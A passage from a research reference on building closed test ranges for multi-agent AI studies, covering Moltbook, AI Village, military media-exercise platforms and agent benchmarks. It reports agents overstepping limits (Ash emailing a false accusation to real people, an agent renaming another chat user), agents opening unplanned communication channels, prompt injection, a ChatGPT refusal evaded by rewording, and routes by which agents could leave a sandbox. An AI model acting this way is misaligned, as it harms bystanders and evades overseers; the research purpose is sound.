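Li tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0, while one with gaps of 5 minutes, 9 hours and 20 minutes scores above 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% as influenced by humans (above 1) and the rest as unclear.

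Programs can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running. They took this as a sign of automation because the accounts acted in rapid bursts, with about a quarter of the gaps between actions lasting less than a second. Their analysis included comments, while Li's used only posts, but it still shows that irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is posting.

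Li's main check on the method was an outage in early February, after which every agent needed new login credentials. The check is inconclusive because Li reports in one place that irregular accounts came back first, as expected if people were running them, and in another that regular accounts resumed before human operators returned. Li also had no accounts known for certain to be autonomous or human-steered to test the labels against.

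Li's work on viral stories is more useful for range builders. Before the outage, 17.2% of posts were about "my human". The phrase appeared in Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. An observer who had not read the instructions could easily have taken the theme for a custom the agents had developed themselves.

Human intervention can be hard to spot even in a small study. Shapira and colleagues first thought that two of their agents had fallen into an endless conversation, and an alarmed owner took Flux down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents going. The researchers discovered this because they had the Discord logs and knew the participants. Researchers studying Moltbook had neither advantage.

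### Spam and moderation

Moltbook had flagged 10% of posts and 1.1% of comments as spam in the data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues. These figures depend on the forum's filter, so the true amount of spam could be higher or lower.

Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the forum comments in Li's initial data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a shared script. Their share later fell to 0.5%, which Li attributes to an intervention by the platform. Other accounts soon began posting in bulk, one of them with a typical gap of three seconds between comments.

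The agents did little moderating themselves. They cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that 10–20% of votes on Reddit are downvotes. The team also found that API keys and login tokens leaked on the agents' platform stayed up. A copy of a human forum that relies on votes to hide bad posts may therefore fail to hide them when all its members are agents, even if the voting software works perfectly.

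### AI Village

AI Village is a smaller, longer-running project by AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities. Its agents work together in public on open-ended goals. They have their own computers, a group chat, email and Google Docs, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

The published findings are mostly anecdotes. In November 2025, AI Digest reported that the agents had spent 11 days on a puzzle game, mostly struggling with deployment bugs and logins, and had sent more than 120 marketing emails. A language model wrote that summary, which carries a warning that it may be inaccurate. One of the agents later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, under an account labelled as a bot, that the group had raised $115 from three supporters for Doctors Without Borders (Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot), 2026). The post also linked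 to a web file where the agents had started publishing the campaign's current state for other software to read. If the post is accurate, the agents already had a group chat and email but still set up another channel to reach outsiders.

### Strangers, blocks and bystanders

An agent named Ash wrote a post on Moltbook about wiping its email. Soon afterwards, acquaintances outside the lab told Shapira and colleagues that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. Nobody in the study had planned for an audience that would judge Ash. Simulated users in a closed range could react the same way, but the range's builder would have to give them a reason to read the post and somewhere to publish the list.

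The agents also ran into problems on the open internet that a range would have to copy deliberately. At the start of the study, they received only the names of lab members and had to find their email addresses, which they sometimes failed to do. When Mira tried to download a paper from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, it was blocked by a check for human users, probably because it was using a cloud server. Doug suggested another address on the same site, which worked. Ash could not post a false accusation on Moltbook because the forum had suspended its account for an unrelated reason, but it had already emailed the accusation to its contacts.

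The accusation was part of a test and named a person who sounded fictitious, but the emails went to real people. Ash had earlier named six researchers in a public post without their consent. The recipients of AI Village's marketing emails and the administrator of DSE wiki had not agreed to take part in an experiment either.

Live studies are also hard to repeat. Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw partway through theirs, and Moltbook's instructions kept changing. Doug and Mira, which shared a server and both ran on Claude, helped or warned each other in three cases. Most of the successful attacks were on Ash, which ran on Kimi. The two groups had different models, servers and owners, and researchers did not try the same attacks on both. A closed range could swap the models between the two servers and run every attack again.

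## Exercise platforms built for human trainees

Armed forces and emergency services copied public media for exercises long before anyone wanted to put AI agents in the copies. NATO set up a media simulation section in August 2006 that at first imitated television news, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *Sixteen Years of Media Simulation Excellence* (2024). Route Fifty's *Army wants to train on its own private Internet* (2012) describes a US Army request for a web portal with imitations of Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, for exercises with 20 to 1,200 users. By 2018, brigades training at Fort Irwin had a mock internet with "Tweeter" in place of Twitter, according to C4ISRNET's *The fake internet the Army uses to train cyberwarriors* (2018).

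"Closed" has a weaker meaning in this field than in this reference. *Best Practices for Incorporating Social Media into Exercises* (2017), by a working group of the US Department of Homeland Security, defines a closed environment as a private online setting that the public cannot see or access. A password-protected website on the public internet meets that definition. Such a site keeps outsiders from mistaking a fictional disaster for a real one, which is the main worry when the users are press officers. When the users are AI agents, the builder also has to prevent them from reaching systems outside the test range.

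### Somulator

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) launched Somulator in 2022 to train people to handle false and manipulative information in a crisis. *Guide to social media training with Somulator* (Bergh, 2024) explains why FFI did not open accounts on the real platforms. Posts there are often visible to everyone, which rules out sensitive scenarios. Most platforms also prohibit fake accounts, so an exercise could lose its accounts and content if the platform detected them. FFI also considered simplified games about fake news, but these can leave out the functions that help rumours spread.

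Writing a copy of even one platform from scratch would have been expensive, so FFI used existing open-source programs: Friendica in place of Facebook, Mastodon for Twitter, Pixelfed for Instagram, PeerTube for YouTube and Ghost for news sites. Somulator therefore emulates these substitutes rather than the original platforms. Participants use working server software, but the site that stands in for Twitter has Mastodon's search and notifications, even if the scenario gives it another name.

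An organiser chooses the clones on a web page and has a working copy a few minutes later. Participants press a "Join" button, which creates an account for them on each site. After the session, the organiser can delete the whole installation.

FFI's main addition is a control module for the exercise staff, or controllers. The controllers have their own accounts, which Bergh calls distribution channels and which participants can't tell apart from ordinary ones. They prepare posts in a spreadsheet, upload them and choose which accounts will publish them. They can release the posts one at a time, in batches or on a schedule, which they can pause if the exercise runs late. This lets one person run many accounts. The module also keeps a list of the controllers' accounts so that controllers don't accidentally post from a participant's account.

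*Creating content for social media training in Somulator* (Byrknes and Bergh, 2024) gives an example in which a fictional country, Brutopia, wants to weaken its neighbour. After a terrorist attack on mobile phone masts, Brutopia spreads a false story that hospitals have orders to implant 5G chips in patients. To stage this, the controllers could publish the story on a made-up news site and link to it from several accounts posing as local residents. They could then raise the like counts on those posts, which Somulator lets them set, and release a stream of unrelated posts to make the story harder to pick out. If participants playing hospital staff reply, the controllers could answer with posts written on the spot.

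### What Somulator's makers say it lacks

According to Byrknes and Bergh, the clones are limited because they have no genuine, active users who post holiday photos or comment on the news, and because they do not automatically select which content to spread. They usually show posts in chronological order. Bergh doubts that recommendation algorithms would work in a training session, because there are too few users, they do not stay long enough, and their accounts have no history.

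The controllers make up for the missing algorithms by manually choosing which group of participants should see which posts, then making those participants followers of the right accounts. This works for training, but the results of an experiment on public discoverability with the same set-up would mostly reflect how the controllers had assigned followers.

Producing posts for the missing users takes labour, and Byrknes and Bergh compare three ways to do it. Writing them by hand gives the most control but takes the longest. Reusing real posts is faster, though they may be out of date or under copyright. A language model is also fast, but it needs detailed instructions and may refuse. ChatGPT declined to write a one-sided article in praise of Vladimir Putin when they told it that the arguments need not rest on facts and that a Ukrainian newspaper would publish the article. It wrote the article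 once they removed those two details. A range whose simulated users all run on one model may therefore contain less of the content that model tends to refuse.

Other exercise builders have combined these methods. In *On Using Synthetic Social Media Stimuli in an Emergency Preparedness Functional Exercise*, Hampton, Bhatt and colleagues created an artificial Twitter stream of over 32,000 messages from converted microblog posts, hand-written posts and a control set. The stream gave press officers from hospitals, fire departments and local government valid, misleading and irrelevant information. Defense One's *A New Social-Media Simulator Is Helping US Troops Train for Hybrid War* (2017) describes Cubic's commercial simulator, which harvests and remixes real tweets. Cubic's representatives said that US military units up to the level of combatant commands were adopting it.

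### ChirpEX and SMEIR

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States runs ChirpEX, a social media site used only for exercises. Argonne's *News Media Simulation* (2025) describes staff who post as the public and the press. They write some messages beforehand and release them at set times, and they improvise others in response to participants' actions. Each participating agency has an account from which it can post, monitor and reply. Argonne lists national exercises it has recently taken part in, such as GridEx, but the list covers its whole media service, so ChirpEX may not have run in all of them.

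Argonne has also argued against copies. Another of its pages, *Real-time Social Media Play*, recommends locked accounts on the real Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, visible only to approved participants, and claims "unparalleled realism" at no cost. *Exercise Training Network*, the Argonne page that advertises ChirpEX, still makes the same argument. Locked accounts give trainees the real interface and tools, but they hide the exercise from strangers, so they can't show how a stranger would find a post. They also leave the exercise dependent on the platform's rules, which was FFI's objection.

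SMEIR (Social Media Environment and Internet Replication) is a US system for isolated military networks. TechConnect's listing, *Social Media Environment and Internet Replication (SMEIR)*, advertises copies of websites and social media, a tool for managing exercises, generated malicious traffic and large libraries of content. This promotional text is weak evidence of how well the parts work. There is better evidence that soldiers have used the system. A Gizmodo article quotes the writers Brooking and Singer, who describe SMEIR as part of training at Fort Polk in Louisiana, alongside fake villages and actors who play civilians and journalists.

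### Adding a social network to CyberX

CyberX is an exercise of the Royal Military College of Canada and the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which student teams defend networks against attackers while flying simulated drones. It started in 2018 as a technical range. Its imitation internet had websites and programs that generated web, email and file-transfer traffic, but nowhere for fictional people to talk to each other. *CyberX 2.0*, by Knight, Leblanc and colleagues, describes how the organisers added an information environment, which they used in 2024 with over 200 participants.

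The software was a Mastodon server called Blubber and a tool called Pandora, which the organisers used to create fictional people, manage their accounts, moderate posts and generate new ones with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The organisers invented a territorial dispute between fictional nations and brought in students from a course on cyber statecraft. Some students joined the attacking and defending teams, where they searched Blubber for intelligence and ran deception campaigns. Others worked for the referees and kept the true version of events in circulation. The students prepared accounts and dialogue before the exercise. Spreading disinformation from an account risked exposing it, so they had reason to post truthfully from some accounts and save them for later.

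The organisers also gave teams a reason to read the posts. In one scenario, a government official and a defence contractor use Blubber to discuss a secret missile deployment. A team that studies the whole conversation can find login details for the contractor's network, use them to get technical documents, and plan an attack on the air defence system. Agents will need similar reasons to visit a copied forum, such as the unsolved tasks that drew them to OpenAI's improvised board.

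CyberX used two outside services, which would cause problems in a strictly closed range. All exercise traffic stayed inside a private network, but participants coordinated their teams on the real Discord, so anyone studying teamwork from Blubber's logs alone would have missed those conversations. Pandora also reached GPT-4 Turbo through OpenRouter. A closed range would need a model running inside it or posts written in advance.

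The four systems compare as follows.

| System | Services it copies | Where the posts come from | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somulator | Four social platforms and news sites | Controllers, by hand, by reuse or with a language model | Password-protected websites |
| ChirpEX | One exercise-only social platform, used with a separate news site | Argonne's staff, scripted or improvised | Exercise participants only |
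| SMEIR | Websites and social media | Content libraries and customised material | Closed network, according to its promoters |
| CyberX | One social platform inside an imitation internet | Students, referees and a language model | Private network, with Discord outside it |

### GHOSTS and its simulated users

The four exercise systems mostly supply people and posts for the trainees to read. GHOSTS, an open-source framework from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, generates activity on the computers themselves. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) calls the framework's simulated users NPCs, or non-player characters, a term from video games.

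A GHOSTS client is a program that runs on a machine in the range and imitates a person using it. Carnegie Mellon University says it can, among other things, browse the web, create and edit office documents, send and answer email, and run terminal commands. The clients follow timelines of activities. According to the Software Engineering Institute's documentation, *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, a timeline assigned to a group applies to every machine in it, so a builder can give a whole department the same working day. A central server tracks the clients' activities and can send them new ones during a run.

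This sort of background activity suits network defence, where trainees must find an attacker's traffic among everyone else's. Emails of plausible size and timing are enough for traffic monitoring. They are less clearly suited to a study of coordination, where an agent that asks a colleague for a file needs a reply that answers the question. The framework also has a social media server, modelled on X, where the clients can post and interact. A range builder would have to check whether their posts make sense to an agent that reads and replies to them.

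Most web addresses lead nowhere in closed networks. Another GHOSTS component addresses this problem. It is called Pandora but does a different job from the CyberX tool of the same name. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the GHOSTS component works out what a client most likely requested, creates that content and sends it back. It can also serve fixed pages that the exercise staff have prepared.

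Invented pages make the network look larger, but they could mislead researchers studying how agents find each other. On the real web, an agent that guesses the address of a forum usually gets an error and stops looking. If every guess produces a plausible page, the agent may settle on a forum where no other agent will appear. Two agents that request the same address would also need to get the same text, or they might believe they are reading a shared page when they are not. Fixed pages avoid both problems but take more preparation.

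People did this work before such tools existed, and sometimes alongside them. Sonets (2016) wrote a master's thesis on reducing the manual labour of the "user simulation team" in a cyber defence exercise.

### What the evaluations measured

Exercises are usually judged by whether they feel real. The Software Engineering Institute (2017) holds that an exercise has no value unless it feels real. The available evaluations mostly follow this standard and rely on the opinions of participants and organisers.

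The fullest claims for Somulator are in FFI's *Somulator* (2022), a fact sheet that also covers later events. At the Norwegian Defence University College, 160 students ran a simulated headquarters during the two-week exercise Comprehensive Shield, with Somulator as their information environment. FFI reports that in an exit survey the students found it realistic and much needed, but gives no scores. The college's head of communication called it a "quantum leap" over earlier methods, though the college was itself a participant. In another exercise, Capital Shield, up to 3,000 participants could sign in from their own devices, but the fact sheet does not give the number who signed in or posted anything.

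The evidence for CyberX is similar. Knight and colleagues judge the new information environment very successful and say that it improved learning, but they report no test results and no comparison with earlier years. They also say that the organisers had to work hard to keep the attackers' story, the defenders' story and the true one consistent, even with a language model writing posts.

Criticism from trainees has been more useful for finding faults. In a pilot workshop with Somulator, participants complained that the posts were about things they would normally ignore, so they did not know how to judge them. Bergh's remedy is to brief participants better on what kind of person they are playing. Byrknes and Bergh likewise conclude from feedback and observation that success depends mainly on content that is relevant to the participants and resembles real manipulation.

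As a more objective measure, Bergh suggests using data from the clones to compare how often participants share false and true posts. A higher proportion of true posts at the end of a course would be some evidence of learning, especially with a comparison group. It would not establish the clones' fidelity, since people could learn to spot false stories on a feed that spreads them quite differently from the real platform.

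### From trainees to agents

Bergh's remedy depends on people being willing to pretend. A trainee who knows that the site is a clone can still practise a press officer's job on it. A researcher can give an agent the same briefing, but instructing the agent to treat the site as real reveals that it is not. If the briefing also orders the agent to monitor social media, the researcher will not learn whether it would have done so unprompted. Without a briefing, the site has to be convincing and relevant on its own, which is where the pilot workshop went wrong.

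Controllers are even harder to carry over. In the first three hours of OpenAI's improvised board, agents posted a message about every nine seconds. No controller could read and sensibly answer messages at that rate, and a study might need hundreds of runs. Improvised replies would also make the runs hard to compare, because two controllers would answer the same message differently, which might change the agents' behaviour.

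Scheduled posts avoid this, since every run can have the same ones. Somulator's schedule runs on clock time, which suits people who all work through the same morning, but an agent may finish its task in two minutes and never see a post planned for ten o'clock. Releasing posts after a certain number of the agent's steps, or when it first opens the site, would keep the content the same for fast and slow agents. An experiment could also use the adjustable likes to show one group of agents a post with three likes and another group the same post with three hundred, with everything else unchanged.

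Moderation would need more work. FFI built Somulator partly because real platforms delete fake accounts, which the controllers need to run the exercise. In CyberX, the referees used moderation tools to keep posts in line with the aims of the exercise, not to enforce a platform's rules. A researcher studying whether agents stop posting, move elsewhere or make backups when a moderator removes their messages, as some did on DSE wiki, would have to add rules and a person or program to apply them.

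Somulator, ChirpEX and Blubber copy services where people address the public, because their trainees are learning to deal with rumours and propaganda. Agents that write code or share research tasks are more likely to need a team chat, a shared document or a package repository. Somulator runs each program in its own container, which leaves room for organisations to add others, and Bergh gives an email service as an example.

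## Self-hosted services built for agent tests

Benchmark designers have already built private copies of team chats, shared documents and forums for AI agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Most of these benchmarks measure how well one agent does office or web work, so the copies only have to work for a single agent. A study of coordination also needs the copies to let agents interact with each other, and the four methods designers have used differ in how far they allow this.

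### Real software in containers

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses open-source programs filled with data from real sites, so that its websites do not change between tests. Its forum runs Postmill, a program similar to Reddit, and holds 95 communities, 127,390 posts and 661,781 users. The benchmark also has a shop, a GitLab site for shared code, a map and an offline copy of English Wikipedia with its own search.

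WebArena's forum has no simulated users, although it looks busy, so nobody answers the questions that agents post there. One task, for example, is to ask whether a person needs a car in New York.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) takes the same approach and adds simulated colleagues. It recreates the internal network of a fictional software company with four open-source services: Rocket.Chat for team chat, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking tasks, and GitLab for code and wiki pages. The agent under test works there as an employee, with a browser, a code editor and a terminal. Each simulated colleague has a profile with a name, a role, responsibilities and a list of chat channels, and a language model writes the replies. In one task, the agent fills in a US tax form and has to ask the finance director on Rocket.Chat about two ambiguous questions.

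One agent used Rocket.Chat in an unplanned way. It could not find the right person, so it changed another user's name to that person's. Xu and colleagues list this among the agents' failures. It is a failure as office work, but it is useful for studying coordination because the agent changed something that every other member of the chat could see. A copy of the software that offered only "send" and "read" would not have allowed this. The change also suggests that the agent's account had unusual powers, since Rocket.Chat normally lets only administrators rename other people.

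TheAgentCompany does little to test whether agents can discover chat channels, because its staff list puts the agent in all of them from the start. The agent never has to find a channel or ask to join one.

The benchmark took 20 people about 3,000 hours to build, over more than two months. That time included creating 175 tasks with their data and scoring programs, so reusing only the services in a range should take much less.

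Later projects have extended both benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) added a customer database and finance tasks to TheAgentCompany. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the same four services but gives agents task-specific tools for them. Such tools can limit what an agent can do. If no tool renames users, for example, the agent cannot rename them even though the server supports it. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a successor to WebArena with audited tasks and answers and more predictable scoring. WebArena's original scores, such as the 14.41% of tasks completed by the best GPT-4 agent in 2023, are now mainly of historical interest.

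*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a live Slack workspace only to produce its content. People acted as project leads, and agents with their own Slack and GitHub accounts worked for them as research assistants. Together they produced 15 channels with about 3,000 messages, of which people wrote 35% and substantially rewrote about another 35%. The researchers then exported the history and gave the agents under test read-only tools for searching it, so these agents can study how others worked together but cannot take part.

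### Mocked tools

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote their services as small Python functions to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The Slack environment has 11 functions, and the office environment, with email, a calendar and a file drive, has 24. A data object holds the current state. Sending a message changes the object, and reading a channel returns part of it. The scoring program compares the object before and after the run.

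Some other test systems use a language model to generate the services' replies. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injected instruction might fool that model as well as the agent.

AgentDojo's mocks store what agents write, so two agents could exchange messages if a researcher connected both to the same object, but only through the functions provided. This limit keeps the service simple enough that a researcher can read all of its code in an afternoon and reset it by creating a new object.

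According to *PI-Hunter* (2026), AgentDojo's successor, AgentDyn, keeps the original four environments and adds three for shopping, GitHub and daily life. The GitHub environment includes comments on issues, another place where one agent could leave text for the next.

### A simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with 12 applications, including Messages, Chats, Emails and Files, and 101 tools for using them. Each of its ten "universes" is the complete content of one fictional person's phone. Data is consistent across the applications, so a contact in the email program also appears in the messaging program.

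The simulated clock keeps running while an agent thinks. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering a cab and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. AgentDojo has no such waits, because nothing happens there until the agent acts.

A separate setting controls which events the system pushes into the agent's context and which the agent has to look up. In a coordination study, a researcher could notify one group of agents of each new message and leave another group to check for themselves, with the same messages in both. On real chat software, the researcher would usually have to alter the program that connects the agent to the server.

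Gaia2 can host several agents in one environment, but its main multi-agent test is quite restricted. The test replaces applications with agents that operate them. To find a message, the main agent has to ask the Chats agent, which searches and reports back. *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, notes that the main agent cannot see the other agents' tool results and that researchers can choose what share of the applications to replace. The application agents act only when called. This tests whether an agent can delegate through a channel it already has, but not whether it would look for a channel or for other agents.

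The platform can also add disturbances. By default, one tool call in ten fails at random, and ten unrelated events, such as new emails, arrive each minute. A range builder could also add unrelated events so that agents don't treat every new message as part of the study.

### Websites written by coding agents

In the newest method, a coding agent writes the copy. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, gave a coding agent screenshots of 149 websites. The agent wrote a working site for each, with a database and a script for resetting it, then tested the site in a browser and fixed what failed. On average, each site cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes, including writing the tasks.

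Four graduate students tested a sample of these sites. Sign-up worked in 94% of cases, login in 95% and search in 81%, the lowest of the six functions tested. The search figure measures whether search worked, not whether it returned the same results in the same order as the original site. A coding agent that has seen only screenshots has to invent its own ranking rules because it has no access to the original's.

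Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, built fewer copies and put more human work into them. They recorded people using the original services, and a coding agent used the recordings to build six sites called FaraEnvs, including an email service and a calendar. People reviewed each site, usually three to five times, until it behaved like the original service in the recordings. The email service holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT company, with matching project threads and calendar invitations.

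This procedure preserves what people did while being recorded. No ordinary user would have written messages as folder names, so a clone made from recordings of people installing packages might well have lacked the channel that OpenAI's agents used.

*WebFactory* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has ten families of sites, including one for communication, and keeps their content in fixed data files so that each test starts from the same version. *WebAnything* (2026) automates the copying further. Given a site's address, it rebuilds what a browser can observe, and its copies support 12,984 tasks that the system has run and accepted.

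Generated sites can look right but not work. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, found an average of 12.4 defects per environment across 500 generated environments, such as broken links or a value that differed between two pages. Repairs raised the share of tasks that were possible from 48.6% to 94.8%. In a coordination study, a broken link to the message board could be mistaken for a lack of interest, because the log would show only that no agent visited the board.

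The repaired sites change their stored data only at points the designers have marked, such as the button that submits an order. Each marker lists the fields that may change there, and the system rejects any other change. An agent could still hide a message in a permitted field, such as the delivery note on an order, but it could not find a writable place the designers had overlooked. Both improvised boards in 2026 depended on such places.

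The table compares the four methods.

| Method | Cost | Reset | Agents at once | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in containers | High with tasks included: about 3,000 hours for Xu and colleagues | A few seconds to a minute per site in WebArena | One in the published tests; the software can serve many | Nearly all, including side effects, unless the builder switches them off |
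| Mocked tools | Low; a few functions for each service | Immediate, with a new data object | One; more if they share the object | Only what the functions offer |
| Simulated phone | High at first, low for each further scenario | Reload the starting state | One or several | Messages, timing and notifications, but no independent servers |
| Sites written by coding agents | $3.60 each for Chae and colleagues; more with human review | Restore the database or data files | One in the published tests; more if the copy has a shared database | What the screenshots, recordings or specification show |

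Real software is usually the best choice for studying coordination, even though it takes more resources, because the researcher does not have to predict which features agents will use. The other methods suit narrower questions. For example, a mock is enough to test whether agents check a shared list twice, and Gaia2's clock and notifications are suited to studying how agents wait.

### Features that designers remove on purpose

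Some differences between a copy and its original are deliberate. WebFactory's sites start with the agent already logged in, skip passwords and second login steps, and switch off bot detection and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out). WebArena also logs its agents in automatically, using a saved cookie. Li and colleagues removed the ability to post. When Awadallah and colleagues collected training examples on live websites, they did not let their agent create accounts or post on forums. None of their six clones is a forum, so the agent could not practise posting on one there either.

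These choices make sense in a test of skill. If an agent fails to book a hotel because it couldn't read a distorted word, the result doesn't measure its ability to compare prices. Removing the puzzle also makes results easier to repeat, since a site's bot detection might block one run and allow the next. On live sites, the restrictions protect other people.

In a study of coordination, the same barriers help determine where agents meet. If a forum requires an account and a CAPTCHA while a wiki lets anyone edit, agents that cannot get into the forum may gather on the wiki. If the builder removes the forum's barriers, the agents may gather there instead, and the researcher will conclude that agents prefer forums. Barriers can also give agents something to talk about, as arXiv's check for human users did for Doug and Mira.

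Automatic login also fixes each agent's identity in advance. An agent that signs up for itself can choose a name, open several accounts or share a password with another agent. The agents on DSE wiki chose their own names, so outsiders cannot count them. Giving each agent one fixed account makes analysis much easier, but the range then cannot reproduce these behaviours.

Awadallah and colleagues also stopped their agent from typing complicated search URLs directly, so that it would learn to use the pages. In a test range, the same rule would prevent an agent from discovering unlinked pages by guessing or constructing their URLs.

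Keeping every barrier also causes problems, because some only get in the way. A login code sent to a mobile phone, for example, would stop every agent in a range with no phones. It is better to make each barrier a setting, report which ones were on, and run some groups with and without those that might affect the result.

### A build with four services

No email list appears in the published descriptions of these environments. Several environments have email, including AgentDojo, Gaia2 and FaraEnvs, but the descriptions cover only individual inboxes, with no list address that forwards to subscribers and no public archive where agents could find old messages. TheAgentCompany has no mail server among its four services. A clone in one of the larger collections might include an undocumented list.

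The following build adds a mailing list to a chat server, a forum and a document store. It combines methods from the published systems with ordinary server administration. Suppose ten agents must each clean a different data file, and all ten files contain the same fault. The study tests whether one agent's solution reaches the others, and through which service.

Open-source software exists for all four services. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists Mattermost, Rocket.Chat and Zulip for chat, Discourse, Forem and NodeBB for forums, and Nextcloud, Seafile and ownCloud for files. Its email candidates are mainly for sending newsletters and bulk mail from one sender to many people, so a discussion list needs different software, such as Mailman with its web archive, HyperKitty, and a mail server such as Postfix.

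The builder first sets up a private name server inside the range, which translates each service's name into an internal address and does not resolve public internet names. TheAgentCompany uses a single host name with a different port number for each service, over unencrypted connections. This is simple, but giving each service its own name looks more like a normal set of websites. The researchers should own these names, because a mistake in the network settings could otherwise send an agent's traffic to a stranger's server. TheAgentCompany's internal host name is the same as that of the project's public website.

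Encrypted sites also need certificates. Public certificate authorities cannot check a server they cannot reach, so the builder usually creates a private authority and configures every machine in the range to trust it. Browsers and programming languages often keep their own lists of trusted authorities, and the builder can easily miss one. An agent might then open the forum in its browser but get a security error when it requests the same page from a Python script. The builder should test each service with every tool the agents have.

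Mail has to work before the forum does, because Discourse normally sends new users a confirmation message. Mailman does the same for new subscribers. Each of the ten agents therefore needs a mailbox and a way to read it. If the study includes sign-up, the agents should receive only a mailbox, so that they have to register for the forum, join the list and find the chat rooms themselves. Their accounts should have only ordinary rights, unless the study is about administrators.

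### Content and colleagues

An empty forum does not look like a place to ask for help, so the next step is to load past posts or messages. WebArena took its posts from real sites, which gives variety, but a model may have seen the same posts in training. FaraEnvs generates its content from a description of a fictional person. SlackBench uses conversations that people and agents wrote while working on real projects. This method takes the most work and probably gives the most natural conversations. Its makers still had to rewrite messages that sounded too much like AI, correct false statements and replace real passwords for software services with fake ones.

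Content should be consistent across the four services. If someone posts on the forum that the import guide is in the shared folder, the guide has to be there, with an earlier date and an author who also exists in the chat. Gaia2 handles this by generating linked facts in order, so later content depends on what is already there.

Dates and search need extra care. If every post arrived on the day of installation, or the last post is two years old, an agent may recognize the forum as a copy. If the builder loads posts directly into a database, the software may not add them to its search index. HyperKitty updates its index through a scheduled job, so a message can be in the archive for a while before it is searchable. In the example, an agent that searches the archive one minute after another has posted the solution may find nothing. If the original service has the same delay, the builder should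 keep it. The builder should also test separately whether the search results resemble the original's.

In TheAgentCompany, an agent can reach simulated colleagues by direct message or in their channels. Xu et al. estimate that one exchange costs at most $0.024, or $240 for 10,000 exchanges, at the prices they used. The estimate assumes 3,000 tokens of input, and a colleague who has to read a long forum thread would need more. Xu et al. also checked the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found a problem with a colleague's behaviour in only one run.

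In a simulated company, the agent has a reason to ask those colleagues questions, but in a coordination study they could spoil the result. If a simulated engineer knows how to fix the data files, all ten agents may ask the engineer, and the researcher won't learn whether they would have asked each other. The colleagues should therefore not know the solution, and should not pass messages between agents unless the study allows it. One of them can moderate the forum under written rules. Larger groups of model-driven users raise questions about validity that go beyond installing the software.

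According to Milsom, TheAgentCompany defines its colleagues in a file and loads them into Rocket.Chat's database with a script, so their identifiers and channels stay the same in every run. The same script could create their accounts on the forum and the list.

### Recording reads and writes

The study has to establish who posted the solution and who saw it. Writes are easier to track than reads because each service stores them. FaraEnvs copies the database before and after a run and lists the rows that differ. That is enough to check that an agent sent an email, but a message that one agent posts and another deletes during the run may leave no difference. The build therefore has to log each change as it happens.

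Tracking what an agent reads requires several logs. A proxy server in front of the web services can record every page the agent requests, along with the account and the time. This works less well for chat, where a browser often receives many messages over one open connection, so the chat server has to record which messages it sent to whom. Delivery of an email doesn't show that the agent read it, so the mail server should log when the agent opens each message.

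A server's logs show what it sent, which may be more than the model saw. If a forum page contains 40 posts and the agent's program cuts off long pages, the model may see only the first 20. The agents' transcripts show what reached the model. To match them with the server logs, researchers need synchronized clocks on every machine. Gaia2 avoids this matching because one program records every event. All logs should be kept on a machine that the agents cannot reach.

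In the example, suppose the solution appears on the forum at 10:02 and a second agent uses it at 10:09. With only the write log, the researcher cannot rule out that the second agent worked it out alone. If the read log shows the agent opening the thread at 10:07, copying becomes much more likely, although a comparison group without the forum would be stronger evidence.

### Reset and isolation

Between runs, the researcher has to reset all four services to the same state. WebArena stores each site's program and data in one container image. To reset a site, the researcher deletes the running container and starts a new one from the image. Milsom reports that TheAgentCompany's services keep data in named volumes, which Docker, the container software, does not delete with the container. If the researcher restarts the containers without clearing the volumes, the first run's messages will still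 be in the chat when the second run starts.

The reset also has to cover the search indexes, the agents' own files and the mail queue, where an undelivered message could otherwise arrive in the next run. Chae and colleagues found that some of their sites filled the database with random content without saving the random seed, so the content changed after a reset. The builder can catch such problems by resetting twice and comparing the results before any agent runs.

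The last step is to check that nothing leaves the network. The firewall should block all outgoing traffic by default. The builder then tries to look up a public domain name, connect to a public address, download a package and send an email to an outside domain from every container. All four attempts should fail and appear in the logs. An empty log may mean that logging is broken. It also helps if the mail server collects messages to outside addresses in a local mailbox, so the researcher can see whom the agents tried to contact.

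Services can leak traffic even when no agent triggers it. Many programs check for updates, and chat and forum servers often fetch a linked page to show a preview. If the chat server can reach the internet, an agent can use it to contact an outside site by posting a link, so the server needs the same restrictions as the agents' machines.

The models are the hardest exception, because many run on a company's servers outside the range. The program that calls the model can also run outside and send only the agent's commands into the range. Simulated colleagues can work the same way. But some model providers offer web search on their own servers, and an agent that uses it bypasses the range's firewall. SlackBench turns web search on because some of its tasks need outside information. In a closed range, web search has to be off, and the researcher should confirm this by asking an agent for a fact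 published that morning.

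## Simulated social networks and how they are validated

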